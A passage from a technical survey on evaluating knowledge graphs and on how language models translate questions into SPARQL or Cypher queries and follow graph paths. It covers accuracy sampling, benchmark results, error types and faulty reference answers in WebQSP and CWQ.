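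A sample of 100 triples gives about as precise an estimate of accuracy for a graph of a billion triples as for one of a hundred thousand. Researchers commonly assume that it takes 45 seconds to work out which entity a triple is about and 25 seconds to verify the fact, so checking several facts about the same entity saves time. In simulations on the DBpedia data, Marchesin and Silvello needed on average 182 separately drawn triples, or about three and a half hours of work, to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points. When they drew entities first and then up to three triples for each, they needed 222 triples but only about two and a half hours.

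An answer usually depends on several triples. In the example answer, Birch's inclusion depends on a chain of three. If each triple has a 95 percent chance of being true and errors are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. At the ends of the sample's interval, 89 and 98 percent per triple, that probability would be about 70 and 94 percent. The full answer, "Birch and Cedar", depends on six triples, so the probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent.

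For that last figure to reach 95 percent, each triple would need a 99.1 percent chance of being true. To demonstrate that accuracy, even reviewers who found no errors would have to check about 450 triples before the lower end of the Wilson interval reached 99.1 percent. At 70 seconds each, that is almost nine hours.

Errors in a real graph often occur together. If the pipeline has merged two firms called Birch, several triples about Birch are likely to be wrong. When 95 percent of triples are right, the share of three-triple chains that are wholly right ranges from 85 percent, if no two errors fall in the same chain, to 95 percent, if errors always fall in the same chains. Assuming that errors are independent therefore gives a figure close to the worst case. A bigger risk is that the sample doesn't reflect the triples the application relies on. A graph can be 95 percent accurate overall and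 much less accurate on ownership, which changes often. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, therefore give priority to the facts that matter most to the application. For the Acme question, that would mean sampling "owns" and "is based in" separately.

### Language models as judges of triples

A language model could check every triple for a fraction of the cost of human reviewers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) tested this on 13,530 labeled triples from three datasets. The false triples from YAGO and DBpedia were errors that people had found in those graphs, while those from FactBench were made by altering true triples. Five models judged the triples from memory and then with passages from a web search.

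The table below gives their F1 for finding false triples. F1 depends on how common false triples are, so the table also includes calculated scores for a coin toss and for a hypothetical judge that flags 90 percent of false triples (its catch rate) and 10 percent of true ones (its false-alarm rate).

| Test set | False triples | Coin toss | Imaginary judge | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 46% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.70–0.90 |
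| DBpedia | 15% | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.20–0.39 |
| YAGO | 1% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01–0.03 |

On artificial errors, the best models did as well as the imaginary judge. On real errors in DBpedia they did much worse, and on YAGO they did no better than chance, although the YAGO test includes only about 14 false triples. Web search helped a great deal on FactBench but little on DBpedia. Even the imaginary judge would be of limited use on YAGO. Out of 1,000 triples, it would flag 9 of the 10 false ones but also 99 true ones, so 11 of every 12 warnings would be mistaken.

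The models were GPT-4o mini and four open ones with 7 to 9 billion weights, all from 2023 or 2024 and far weaker than the best of late 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do, but the gap between artificial and real errors is a reason to distrust tests that contain only artificial ones. In Cui (2026), *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, a small purpose-built classifier was correct on about 89 to 92 percent of triples from Freebase, an older graph. Cui made the false triples by swapping in random entities or relations. Some were easy to spot, such as one in which a person had a release region, but others may be true. The classifier gave a score of 0.9998 to a triple linking the film *The Grudge* to a release in Buenos Aires. This counted as an error because the triple was one of Cui's alterations and Freebase didn't contain it. That is a closed-world assumption,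 which treats missing facts as false, but Freebase is incomplete and the film may well have opened in Buenos Aires.

Hu and colleagues used a newer kind of judge, an AI agent with web search, to check 1,000 triples from GPTKB 2.0. The agent labelled 92.8 percent true and 0.5 percent false, while people checking a smaller sample labelled 94.5 percent true and 2 percent false. The similar shares of true triples don't show that the agent can find the false ones, since a judge that accepted everything would also have come close to the human figure. In their 2024 study of DBpedia, Marchesin and Silvello found that language models performed about as well as low-quality human annotators and made the graph look more accurate than it was.

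Models can still save work when people make the final judgement. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello use the combined votes of several models to sort triples into groups, and people check a sample from each group. If the models are often right, the triples within a group are alike in whether they are correct, so a small sample is enough. Wrong votes mean that reviewers have to check more triples, but the accuracy estimate still rests on human judgement.

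### When Cedar's location is missing

Suppose the row "Cedar is based in Dublin" is missing from the graph, perhaps because the model missed it. The example query still reaches Cedar through Birch but finds no city for it, so the database returns only Birch, with no warning. The result would be the same if Cedar were based in Lyon or if Acme had never owned it.

Checking a sample of triples can't reveal this gap, because a missing triple can't be sampled. The eight remaining triples are all true, so the graph would score 100 percent. A SHACL condition that every company must have a location would catch the gap. A missing "Birch owns Cedar" would shorten the answer in the same way, but no condition would catch it, because many companies have no parent and so can't be required to have one.

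Measuring a graph's completeness requires a separate list of the facts it should contain. For the threat reports, that list was the annotators' triples, and the pipeline found 43 percent of them. If the Acme graph had been built that way and each row had an independent 43 percent chance of being included, all three rows behind Birch would be present only about 8 percent of the time. Facts that appear in several documents would be more likely to be included, since the pipeline has several chances to find them.

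GPTKB 2.0 can serve as a rough outside list for checking what Wikidata lacks. Hu and colleagues looked up 1,000 of its entities and found no Wikidata entry for 36.8 percent. When they searched the web for entities without an entry, they could confirm about nine in ten. So roughly a third of the entities GPT-5.1 named are real but missing from Wikidata, even though Wikidata is far larger. Acme's annual report provides a better list for its own graph, because it names the company's subsidiaries, which can be compared with those in the graph.

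## Translating a question into a graph query

Even a complete and accurate graph is of little use to someone who can't write SPARQL, unless software can turn their question into a query. Language models now do most of this translation. The earlier calculation of minimum accuracy assumed that they get the query wrong for 10 percent of questions. In tests from 2026, the error rate ranged from about 5 percent to well over 50 percent, depending on the system, the graph and the scoring.

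### The steps, and who performs them

A user might ask, "Which companies based in Ireland does Acme control, directly or through others?" The system first recognises the entities, Acme and Ireland, and finds their identifiers. A real register may list several firms named Acme, so the system may have to choose between them. Next it selects the relevant part of the ontology, which is harder with Wikidata's thousands of relations than with the three in the Acme graph. The model then writes the query. The ontology has no relation called "control", so the model has to use "owns" instead and express "directly or through others" with a plus sign. The database runs the query, and the system checks the result and revises the query if something looks wrong.

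*SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) leaves nearly all of these decisions to a model that explores Wikidata much as a human expert would. At each turn the model can search for a name, open an entity's entry, look at examples of how people use a relation, run a query, or stop. A query returns some rows, an empty result, a syntax error, or a notice that it exceeded Wikidata's 60-second limit. For a question about the instruments played by people at the University of Washington's School of Music, the model's first full query contained an identifier it had made up. It ran simpler queries to find the error, opened the right entry and corrected the query, taking 13 actions in all.

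The test questions came from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help with queries. One user wanted Leonhard Euler's doctoral advisers, their advisers, and so on, which requires a repeated path like the one from Acme to Cedar. GPT-4o got 0.6 percent of the test questions exactly right when it wrote a query in one go, and 16.4 percent when it worked as the SPINACH agent. On a separate set of development questions, removing the name search cut the agent's score from 21.4 to 4.6 percent. Newer models would do better, but they still need the search because they can't reliably guess Wikidata's numeric identifiers either.

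SPARQL-LLM, a system from the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, collects and indexes example queries and a summary of which relations connect which classes before anyone asks a question (Smeros, Emonet et al., 2025). When someone asks a question, a model splits it into parts and names the classes it probably involves. The software fetches the 20 most similar examples for each part and the 15 most similar classes for each concept, and the model writes a query from this material.

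The software then compares the query with the summary and reports any mismatch to the model. In one case, the model's query for a protein's gene symbol used the relation "label" on a class that doesn't have it. The software listed the class's relations, and the model switched to "comment". The model usually needs at most three revisions to produce a query that runs, but Smeros and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the query has the right meaning.

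Preparing the material in advance makes SPARQL-LLM fast and keeps its cost to no more than a cent per question, but somebody has to supply good examples. SPINACH works without examples but has to explore the graph's structure again for every question. It reached its limit of 15 actions on about a fifth of the development questions.

### Queries that run and answer a different question

The fact that a query runs is weak evidence that it is right, because a database can detect a query it can't parse but not one that misrepresents the user's question. Singh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs Engine*, using 513 questions about a graph of research papers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was given only a description of the graph's classes and relations, 99 percent of its queries ran, but none returned the right answer. Its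 best score was 42 percent, when the prompt also included sample triples, statistics about the graph and three example questions with their queries.

Small changes to the Acme query show the common kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Change to the query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path | "owns" in place of "owns+" | Birch |
| Wrong filter | No condition on the country | Birch, Cedar, Delta |
| Wrong scope | No condition on the owner | Birch, Cedar |
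| Wrong entity | Birch in place of Acme | Cedar |

All four queries run without a warning. The query with no condition on the owner returns the right names because every Irish company in this small graph happens to belong to Acme. In a full register, it would list every company in Ireland.

Real systems make all of these errors. *CypherGuard* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a path error in a graph that stores each diplomatic relation twice, once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction counts each of Germany's partners twice. The SPINACH agent made a filter error when a user asked what items were published in a certain place. The agent required each item to be a book, which excluded legal acts and other printed matter. A typical scope error is to keep only the first row when the question asks for the largest of something, which drops any ties. Entity errors can be hard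 to see in Wikidata because the identifier "Q610926" doesn't show that the query is about Elvis Presley's first album and not the singer.

Chen and colleagues sort the errors they observed in Cypher queries into eight families, and in seven of them the query still runs. Cypher is a widely used query language for property graphs, in which both things and links can carry their own values, such as the date of a purchase. GPT-5.4-mini's queries ran for 93.5 percent of the 2,348 test questions in CypherBench, a set of graphs made from Wikidata, and returned the right result for 63.4 percent. For about 30 percent, the query ran but returned wrong rows or nothing.

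It isn't always clear which query is wrong. Soru and Oyewale (2026), in *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, examined the question "How many unique authors have written science fiction novels?" DBpedia has two overlapping relations for genre. The benchmark's official query used one and returned 2,892, while the model's query used the other and returned 1,116. Neither query restricts the count to novels. When the model added that restriction, it got zero, because DBpedia classes few works as novels. The official query also seems to contain a scope error. It removes duplicates after counting instead of before, so by SPARQL's usual order of operations it counts an author once for every matching work.

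### Training on the query engine's result

A model can learn to write better queries by running them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several outputs, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to write queries for questions about DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

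For each training question the model writes four queries, and the database runs them. The main part of the reward is the F1 score between the rows returned and the correct answer, or −0.5 if the query fails to run. In the version that never sees a correct query, the total is:

*R* = 3 × (F1 or −0.5) + identifiers + 0.5 × format + length

The last three terms are each between 0 and 1. The model gets half of the identifiers point for using every entity named in the prompt and half for using every relation. The other two terms reward following the output format and keeping the output short. The software then compares each reward with the other three for the same question:

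*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation

Queries with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely.

Suppose the model writes four queries for the Acme question, all short and in the right format. The correct one earns 5.5. The one without the plus sign returns only Birch, so its F1 is 2/3 and it earns 4.5. The one with no condition on the owner returns the right rows but loses the identifiers point, so it also earns 4.5. The last has all the right identifiers but earns only 1 because it has a syntax error. The mean is 3.9. The two wrong queries that run score above it, so this round of training makes them more likely, though the correct one gains most. Once the model writes the correct query more often, the mean rises and those two fall below it. Without the identifiers point, the query with no condition on the owner would tie with the correct one, because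 it happens to return the right rows.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of exactly right answers from 7 to 47 percent, and the share of queries that ran from 50 to 83 percent. After training, 36 percent of questions still had a query that ran but gave a wrong answer. The same model reached 69 percent exactly right answers when Pfeifer and colleagues trained it to imitate correct queries instead. Reinforcement learning is therefore most useful when people have correct answers but no written queries to train on. Both results make the task look easier than it is, because every prompt supplied the right identifiers and relations. The model trained by reinforcement learning correctly answered 93 percent of single-fact questions but only 19 percent of those involving comparisons or superlatives.

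### Scores in 2026

TEXT2SPARQL is an annual contest for systems that translate questions into SPARQL. The 2026 contest used two graphs, DBpedia and a company's private graph. For the private graph, entrants had a small ontology but no documentation. Each graph came with 50 questions in two languages. SPARQL-LLM, running on GPT-5.2, came first of eight entries in every category, as Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*. The table gives F1 scores for the answers from SPARQL-LLM and from ARUQULA, the runner-up in each category.

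| Graph and language | SPARQL-LLM | ARUQULA |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, English | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| DBpedia, Spanish | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Company, English | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Company, German | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Smeros and colleagues emphasise that their system scored up to 59 percent higher than the next best (0.78 against 0.49), but a score of 0.78 still means many wrong or incomplete answers. With only 50 questions, a score of 0.72 has a margin of error of up to 12 points either way, so the lead on DBpedia in English could be partly luck. The leads in the other three categories are larger.

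Most entries did much worse. Soru and Oyewale's better entry, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 0.32 and 0.37. They had let a model rewrite the system's instructions and code over nine versions, testing each on the previous year's DBpedia questions. The score for choosing the right relations never rose above 0.31, while the score for operators such as counting and removing duplicates was about 0.8 from the start. When they tried six different models in the first version, overall accuracy ranged only from 0.15 to 0.23. These results suggest that their system needed information about DBpedia more than a stronger model. They also blame errors in the test itself, and think scores rose in 2026 partly because the organisers had fixed some of those errors.

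*Text2GraphQuery-Bench* (Lyu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, covering property graphs. It gave eight models 2,783 questions to translate into three languages: Cypher, GQL (a newer international standard) and SQL/PGQ (which adds graph patterns to the ordinary database language SQL). A query counts as right only if it returns exactly the same result as the reference query.

When GPT-5.5 wrote GQL without examples, its accuracy fell from 0.648 on easy queries to 0.191 on the hardest. An easy query involves a single entity or link. The hardest involve paths of three or more steps, several linked patterns, or nested calculations. The Acme question would probably be among the hardest, because getting from Acme to Ireland takes at least three steps. With three example queries in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.438 on the hardest queries. Fewer than one in twenty questions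 in the benchmark are this hard, so overall scores are a poor measure of accuracy on them.

The wording of the question affected accuracy even more. Lyu and colleagues wrote each question in several ways and tested Qwen3.7-Max on six graphs, with three examples in the prompt. The model was right 72 to 93 percent of the time when the question spelled out the graph operations, but only 4 to 10 percent when it used business language and left the details implicit. Adding an explanation of the business terms raised accuracy to 20–36 percent. In the Acme example, a user might ask about "our Irish exposure", and the model would have to work out that this means companies, ownership and location.

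These models have successors, and Lyu and colleagues ran them with extended reasoning switched off, so the best systems could probably score higher by the end of 2026.

### Why the same model gets different scores

GPT-5.5's results show how much depends on the query language.

| Language | Valid syntax, no examples | Right result, no examples | Valid syntax, three examples | Right result, three examples |
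|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypher | 97% | 53% | 98% | 55% |
| GQL | 57% | 46% | 81% | 55% |
| SQL/PGQ | 40% | 1.5% | 93% | 51% |

Models have seen a lot of Cypher in training because it has been in use for years, but they have seen little GQL or SQL/PGQ. Without examples, models often wrote the wrong variety of SQL or left out the wrapper that marks a graph pattern. Three examples almost closed the gap for GPT-5.5, so the low scores reflect unfamiliar syntax more than harder questions. For some other models, the gap in SQL/PGQ remained wide. Once the syntax was right, the most common error in both newer languages was matching the question's words to the wrong names in the graph.

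Results also vary within one query language. In *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on four Cypher benchmarks. It scored about 88 percent on two of them and about 65 percent on the other two, one of which was an earlier version of Lyu and colleagues' benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern. Cazzaro and colleagues gave partial credit because some reference queries return more than the question asks for. For a question about which equipment certain work orders require, the reference query returns each item's type as well as its identifier, so exact-match scoring would reject a query that returned only the identifiers. Scores from different benchmarks, or under different scoring rules, therefore can't be compared directly.

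A private graph can be easier for a model to query than a public one, even though models have read about DBpedia and Wikidata in training. In the TEXT2SPARQL contest, SPARQL-LLM did better on the private company graph than on DBpedia. The company graph has only 13 classes and 30 relations, so there are few wrong relations to choose. DBpedia has many more, including near-duplicates like the two for genre. Familiarity can still help. Singh and colleagues cite a model that scored 61 percent on DBpedia, whose identifiers are readable words, and 13 percent on Wikidata, whose identifiers are numbers.

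The SPARQL-LLM team also had examples to work from for the company graph. They had a model write questions and queries from the ontology, ran the queries and threw out those that returned nothing. They also added 50 questions from the previous year's contest. An organisation with a large private ontology, overlapping relations and no past questions shouldn't expect a score of 0.85.

Some organisations can't send their data to an outside provider and need a small model that runs on their own machines. Cazzaro and colleagues generated training queries from each target graph and had a model rephrase them as natural questions. A model with 4 billion weights trained on these questions averaged 74 percent over the four benchmarks, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5. Human experts found that only 65 percent of the rephrased questions kept the exact meaning of their query, so the model that had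 rephrased them had to filter out the bad ones.

### Looking up names and values in the database

Many failed queries contain a name that the graph doesn't, and software can check for this. In *VeriCypher* (Gusarov, Volkova and colleagues, 2026), a model first reviews each query and its result. If the query fails or returns nothing and the cause looks like a wrong name, software extracts the classes, relations and values from the query and looks each one up in the graph. For any that are missing, it finds the most similar names in the graph and passes them to the model, which gets up to three attempts.

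CypherGuard makes similar checks. If a query for films from the "United States" returns nothing, the software searches for stored values containing "United", finds "United States of America", and prompts the model to copy that value exactly. It also measures how often the graph stores a relation in both directions. In the graph, 95 percent of diplomatic relations were stored both ways, so the software restricts the query to one direction to avoid counting Germany's partners twice. This repair is unusual because it corrects a query that already returns a plausible answer.

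On CypherBench, CypherGuard raised GPT-5.4-mini from 63.4 to 88.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 71.8 to 94.7 percent. The gains were smaller on a second set of questions, from 47 to 56 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 57 to 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Looking up values accounts for only a small part of the improvement, since GPT-5.4-mini lost just 2.3 points on CypherBench when Chen and colleagues switched that step off. In tests by Gusarov and colleagues, checking names and relationship patterns added 2.6 points for one model and 3.8 for another. CypherGuard gains more from retrieved examples, from 14 written rules based on past failures, and above all from running each query and revising those that fail or return nothing.

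None of these lookups would catch the missing plus sign, because "Acme", "owns" and "Ireland" are all in the graph, the direction is right, and the query returns a row. The lookup also succeeds if the model picks the wrong one of two firms named Acme. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a query that returns plausible but wrong rows passes all their checks. GPT-5.4-mini still got 270 questions wrong with CypherGuard, and the query ran for all but about four of them. VeriCypher's reviewing model can in principle notice that a query doesn't fit the question, but most of VeriCypher's remaining errors are still mismatches of this kind or involve complex queries.

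Treating an empty result as a failure can also create errors. Suppose a user asks which companies Cedar owns. The graph lists none, so the correct query returns nothing. CypherGuard then reverses the arrows in the query and keeps the new version if it returns data. The reversed query returns Birch, which owns Cedar, so the system would answer "Birch". The ontology can't rule this out, because "owns" connects one company to another in either direction.

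Published scores give little information about how often this happens. Liu and colleagues built their test only from queries that return a result. Cazzaro and colleagues removed questions with empty answers from all four of their benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues removed them from one of their two.

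## Having the model follow paths through the graph

A model can move through the graph link by link, deciding at each step where to go next, instead of writing one query for the whole question. If it reaches a dead end, it can try another path. The drawback is that the database only looks up links, and the model has to work out the answer itself from the links it has collected.

### Three ways to find a path

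*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses beam search, which extends several paths at once and keeps only the most promising. In each round, software lists the relations attached to the end of every path, and the model keeps the best three. The software looks up where those relations lead, and the model again keeps three. The model then judges whether the paths contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, another round begins, for at most three rounds in total. Keeping *N* paths for up to *D* rounds takes at most 2*ND* + *D* + 1 calls to the model, or 22 when both are three.

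The search starts at Acme, whose only relation, "owns", leads to Birch and Delta. The second round reaches Cedar, Cork and Lyon, which fill the three places. The third reaches Dublin, Ireland and France, and the search has to stop there. It has connected Birch to Ireland through Cork, but the path through Cedar ends at Dublin, one link short of Ireland. The model can still answer "Birch and Cedar", because its parametric knowledge almost certainly includes the fact that Dublin is in Ireland. A search that also started from Ireland could find that link in the graph, but it would then have four candidates (Birch, Delta, Cork and Dublin) for three places in the first round.

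Sun and colleagues want the model to fill gaps in the graph. In their example, the graph includes Australia's prime minister but not its majority party, so the model supplies the prime minister's party from memory. If the model still finds the paths insufficient after the last round, it ignores them and answers from memory alone.

In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) have the model plan before it looks anything up. A plan is a sequence of relations, such as "owns, is based in, is in". Software follows the plan from Acme and retrieves two paths, one through Birch to Ireland and one through Delta to France. Reaching Cedar requires a second plan with "owns" twice, because a plan has a fixed length and no equivalent of SPARQL's plus sign. The model then reads all the retrieved paths and answers. Because plans contain no entity names, the model doesn't need retraining when facts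 in the graph change.

The model learns to plan from the shortest paths between the things named in training questions and their answers. The shortest path from Acme to Birch is the single link "owns". A plan learned from that path would leave out the condition about Ireland, so it would reach Delta as well as Birch, the right company.

A planned sequence may also match nothing in the graph. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, prevent this by controlling what the model can write. Software first lists every path of up to two links from the things named in the question. It stores them as a prefix tree, which records, for any beginning of a path, how that path may continue. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one the software sets the probability of every token that would leave the tree to zero:

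*P*(path) = ∏ *P*(*w*ᵢ | question, *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) × *C*(*w*₁ … *w*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the *i*-th token, and *C* is 1 if the text so far begins some path in the tree and 0 otherwise. After "Acme owns", the model can continue only with Birch or Delta, so it cannot write "Acme owns Cedar". Once the model completes a path, the restriction ends and it proposes an answer freely. It produces ten paths, each with an answer, and a second, general-purpose model reads them and writes the final answer.

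The Acme graph contains nine paths that start at Acme, and five of them have at most two links. The longest of those five end at Cedar, Cork and Lyon. Under the two-link limit, the model therefore can't write a path from Acme to Ireland and has to get the countries from memory. With a limit of four, it could write the whole route from Acme through Birch, Cedar and Dublin to Ireland. But the number of paths grows quickly with length in a graph where each thing has hundreds of links. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) avoids listing them in advance by starting with the triples that involve the thing named in the question and updating the set of permitted triples after each one the model writes.

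### What it means that a path exists

Constrained decoding guarantees that every link in a path the model writes is in the graph. Luo and colleagues call this "zero hallucination". The model can still follow an outdated link if it is in the graph.

The path "Acme owns Delta, Delta is based in Lyon" also satisfies the constraint, but it is irrelevant to a question about Irish companies. Luo and colleagues' results show that the constraint does little to select relevant paths. They used WebQSP, a test of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Freebase, and counted a hit when the output contained at least one reference answer. ChatGPT with no graph had a hit rate of 59 percent. When they gave it paths from Llama-3.1-8B, with the constraint but no further training, the rate was only 28 percent, even though every path existed in the graph. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to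 choose useful paths, the rate rose to 93 percent. All three figures come from old models.

The guarantee also does not cover completeness. If Acme had forty Irish subsidiaries, ten paths could not lead to all of them, yet "Birch" alone would count as a hit. The trained system had a hit rate of 93 percent on WebQSP but returned on average 77 percent of the reference answers to a question. On CWQ, a harder test that adds extra conditions to WebQSP's questions, it returned 67 percent.

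It is also unclear whether the path produces the answer. When Luo and colleagues switched the constraint off, the hit rate on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1 percent of the correct answers still came with a path that existed in the graph. The rest came with an invented one. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the model wrote that he was born in Tampa and then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is right. With the constraint on, it gave Mobile as both the birthplace and the answer. The explanation was then true, but the model may have known the answer either way. One could test this by changing Mobile to Tampa in the graph and seeing whether the answer changes too.

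In another of their examples, the question is who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is. The constrained model went from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, which is the right answer. Both links are in the graph, but they show only that the two have a child together, which doesn't establish that they are married. The same two relations would also lead back to Ferguson. A reader who confirms each link still has to decide whether the links support the answer.

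### Agents that learn where to go

Researchers trained software to walk through graphs before language models could do it. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026) adapts one such system, MultiHopKG from 2018, which was trained by reinforcement learning to choose the next link and designed to explore varied routes. MultiHopKG started from a formal query such as "Cedar, is based in, ?", so the adapted version replaces the relation ("is based in") with a numerical representation of the user's whole question.

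Since 2025, several groups have applied reinforcement learning to the language model itself. *Omne-R1* (2025) gives the model two tools for moving through a graph and trains it in three stages: reinforcement learning, imitation of worked answers that the trained model generated, and reinforcement learning again. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) starts training with 500 examples of correct tool use, because a model that can't yet call the tool properly produces few correct calls for reinforcement learning to reward. In *KG-Hopper* (2026), a small model does all its lookups and reasoning in one continuous output, whereas Think-on-Graph makes a new model call for every choice. Luo and colleagues found that Think-on-Graph averaged 11.6 calls and 16 seconds per WebQSP question, compared with 2 calls and 3.6 seconds for their own method.

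As with training on query results, rewarding only the answer would strengthen bad paths to it, like the one through Ferguson's son. KG-Hopper's rewards also cover how the model retrieves and reasons. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026), like Reasoning on Graphs, assumes that someone has already matched the names in the question to the right entries in the graph, so mistakes in that step don't affect its scores.

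Most of this training needs questions with known answers. *RANGER* (2026) creates its own questions by picking a triple from the graph, hiding the direct link and rewarding the agent for finding the object another way. In the Acme graph, it might hide "Cedar is based in Dublin" and ask where Cedar is based. Nothing else in that graph points to Dublin, so every route earns the same reward and the agent learns nothing from the attempt. Only a fairly small share of RANGER's training questions seems to have been informative, and that share depends on how complete and well connected the graph is.

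### Removing links on purpose

Real graphs lack many facts, so it matters what these systems do when a link is missing. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) introduced a test that deletes some of the links on the known path from each question to its answer, then has the system try to answer. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) ran this test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, deleting 40 percent of these links. The table gives the percentage of questions each system got right.

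| Model and test | No graph | Think-on-Graph, all links | Think-on-Graph, links deleted | Explore-over-Graph, links deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

If each link has a 40 percent chance of deletion, a two-link path has a 36 percent chance of remaining intact. Yet Think-on-Graph lost 4 to 8 points, while ChatKBQA, an older system that writes a single query, fell from 76.5 to 39.3 percent on CWQ under the same treatment. In three of the four rows, Think-on-Graph's score with links deleted is about the same as, or lower than, the model's score with no graph, as one would expect if the model was mostly answering from memory. Other routes through the graph may also explain some of why the drop was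 small.

Falling back on memory helps someone who only wants right answers, but it is a problem for someone who chose a graph in order to check them, because an answer from memory looks the same as one from the graph. Software could show when this happens by looking up every link that the answer depends on and marking those it can't find in the graph.

Explore-over-Graph tries to restore the missing links. Software learns a list of numbers for each thing and each relation from the remaining triples, and uses them to score how plausible any new triple would be. The language model then chooses among the top candidates. If Cedar's location were missing, the software might rank Cork first because Cedar's owner is based there. The system would then give the correct answer, "Birch and Cedar", but it would have relied on a false link. A predicted link is a guess, and a user would need to see it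 marked as one, although El Khatib and Difallah describe this recovery as grounded in the graph.

Deleting links can also make a question impossible to answer from the graph, in which case a lower score doesn't show a weakness in the system. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, object that many existing test questions need only a direct lookup. Their benchmark, BRINK, removes the direct link but leaves enough evidence to infer it. For example, a graph might lack the link between two brothers but still record that they have the same parents. In El Khatib and Difallah's comparison, three methods running on GPT-3.5 without special training lost about half their score on BRINK. The best of them, StructGPT, fell from 0.81 to 0.40 in F1. Reasoning on Graphs and another trained system held up better and still scored between 0.6 and 0.7. GPT-3.5 dates from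 2022, so current models may be much better at inferring the missing link.

The harm from a missing link also depends on where it is in the graph. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 systems a small set of supporting triples for each of 1,050 questions and removed up to 30 percent of them in different ways. Every system's F1 score fell most, by 10 to 21 points, when the missing triples were next to the answer. Removing triples near the starting point often did little harm, and some systems improved. In the Acme graph, losing "Birch owns Cedar" removes an answer, but "Acme owns Delta" is only a distraction.

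Questions with several answers were hard even when no triples were removed. Four plain language models that read the triples as text averaged an F1 of 90.8 on questions with one answer and 54.5 on questions with more than one. Removing triples near the answers lowered the average by another 30 points on questions with several answers, about twice the drop on the others.

### Faulty reference answers in WebQSP and CWQ

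About 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 tested their systems on WebQSP, CWQ or both. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked the quality of these datasets. Two annotators independently reviewed each sampled item and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 52 percent of 100 WebQSP items and 49.3 percent of 300 CWQ items to be correct. By the Wilson formula, the true shares are probably between 42 and 62 percent for WebQSP and between 44 and 55 percent for CWQ. Across 16 such datasets, an average of 57 percent of items were correct.

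Some reference answers are wrong. WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others are out of date, such as Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, an office he left in 2016. Some questions have no definite answer, including "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" A question about "the book" written by Charles Darwin has 153 reference answers, 59 of them repeats. Strict matching adds further errors. For example, "Australian dollar" counts as wrong because the reference answer for the name of the Australian currency is "AUD".

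Graph-constrained reasoning has a hit rate of 93 percent on WebQSP, although about half the items are faulty. Even if it scored a hit on every sound question, about 40 of every 100 questions in the set must be faulty ones on which it also scored, or somewhere between 30 and 50 given the size of the audit. Some of these hits are harmless, because the reference list is merely incomplete and any answer on it is right. But a system can also score by reproducing an error. WebQSP's answers come from Freebase, which has had no updates since 2016, and so do the paths that these systems follow. A system that reads Freebase will score by naming Humala as Peru's president, while a model that names the current president will be marked wrong.

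The faults therefore tend to favour systems that use the graph over models that answer from memory, so the deletion tests' scores without a graph may be too low. The faults also make small differences between systems hard to interpret. A two-point lead on WebQSP could reflect better reasoning or a closer match with the annotators' mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 wrote each question together with its answer and a SPARQL query, and software kept the question only if the query returned that answer. This left 10,787 of 15,451 questions. In a manual check of 300, 96 percent were correct. Because of the filter, every question in the dataset is answerable from Wikidata, which is often not true of real users' questions.

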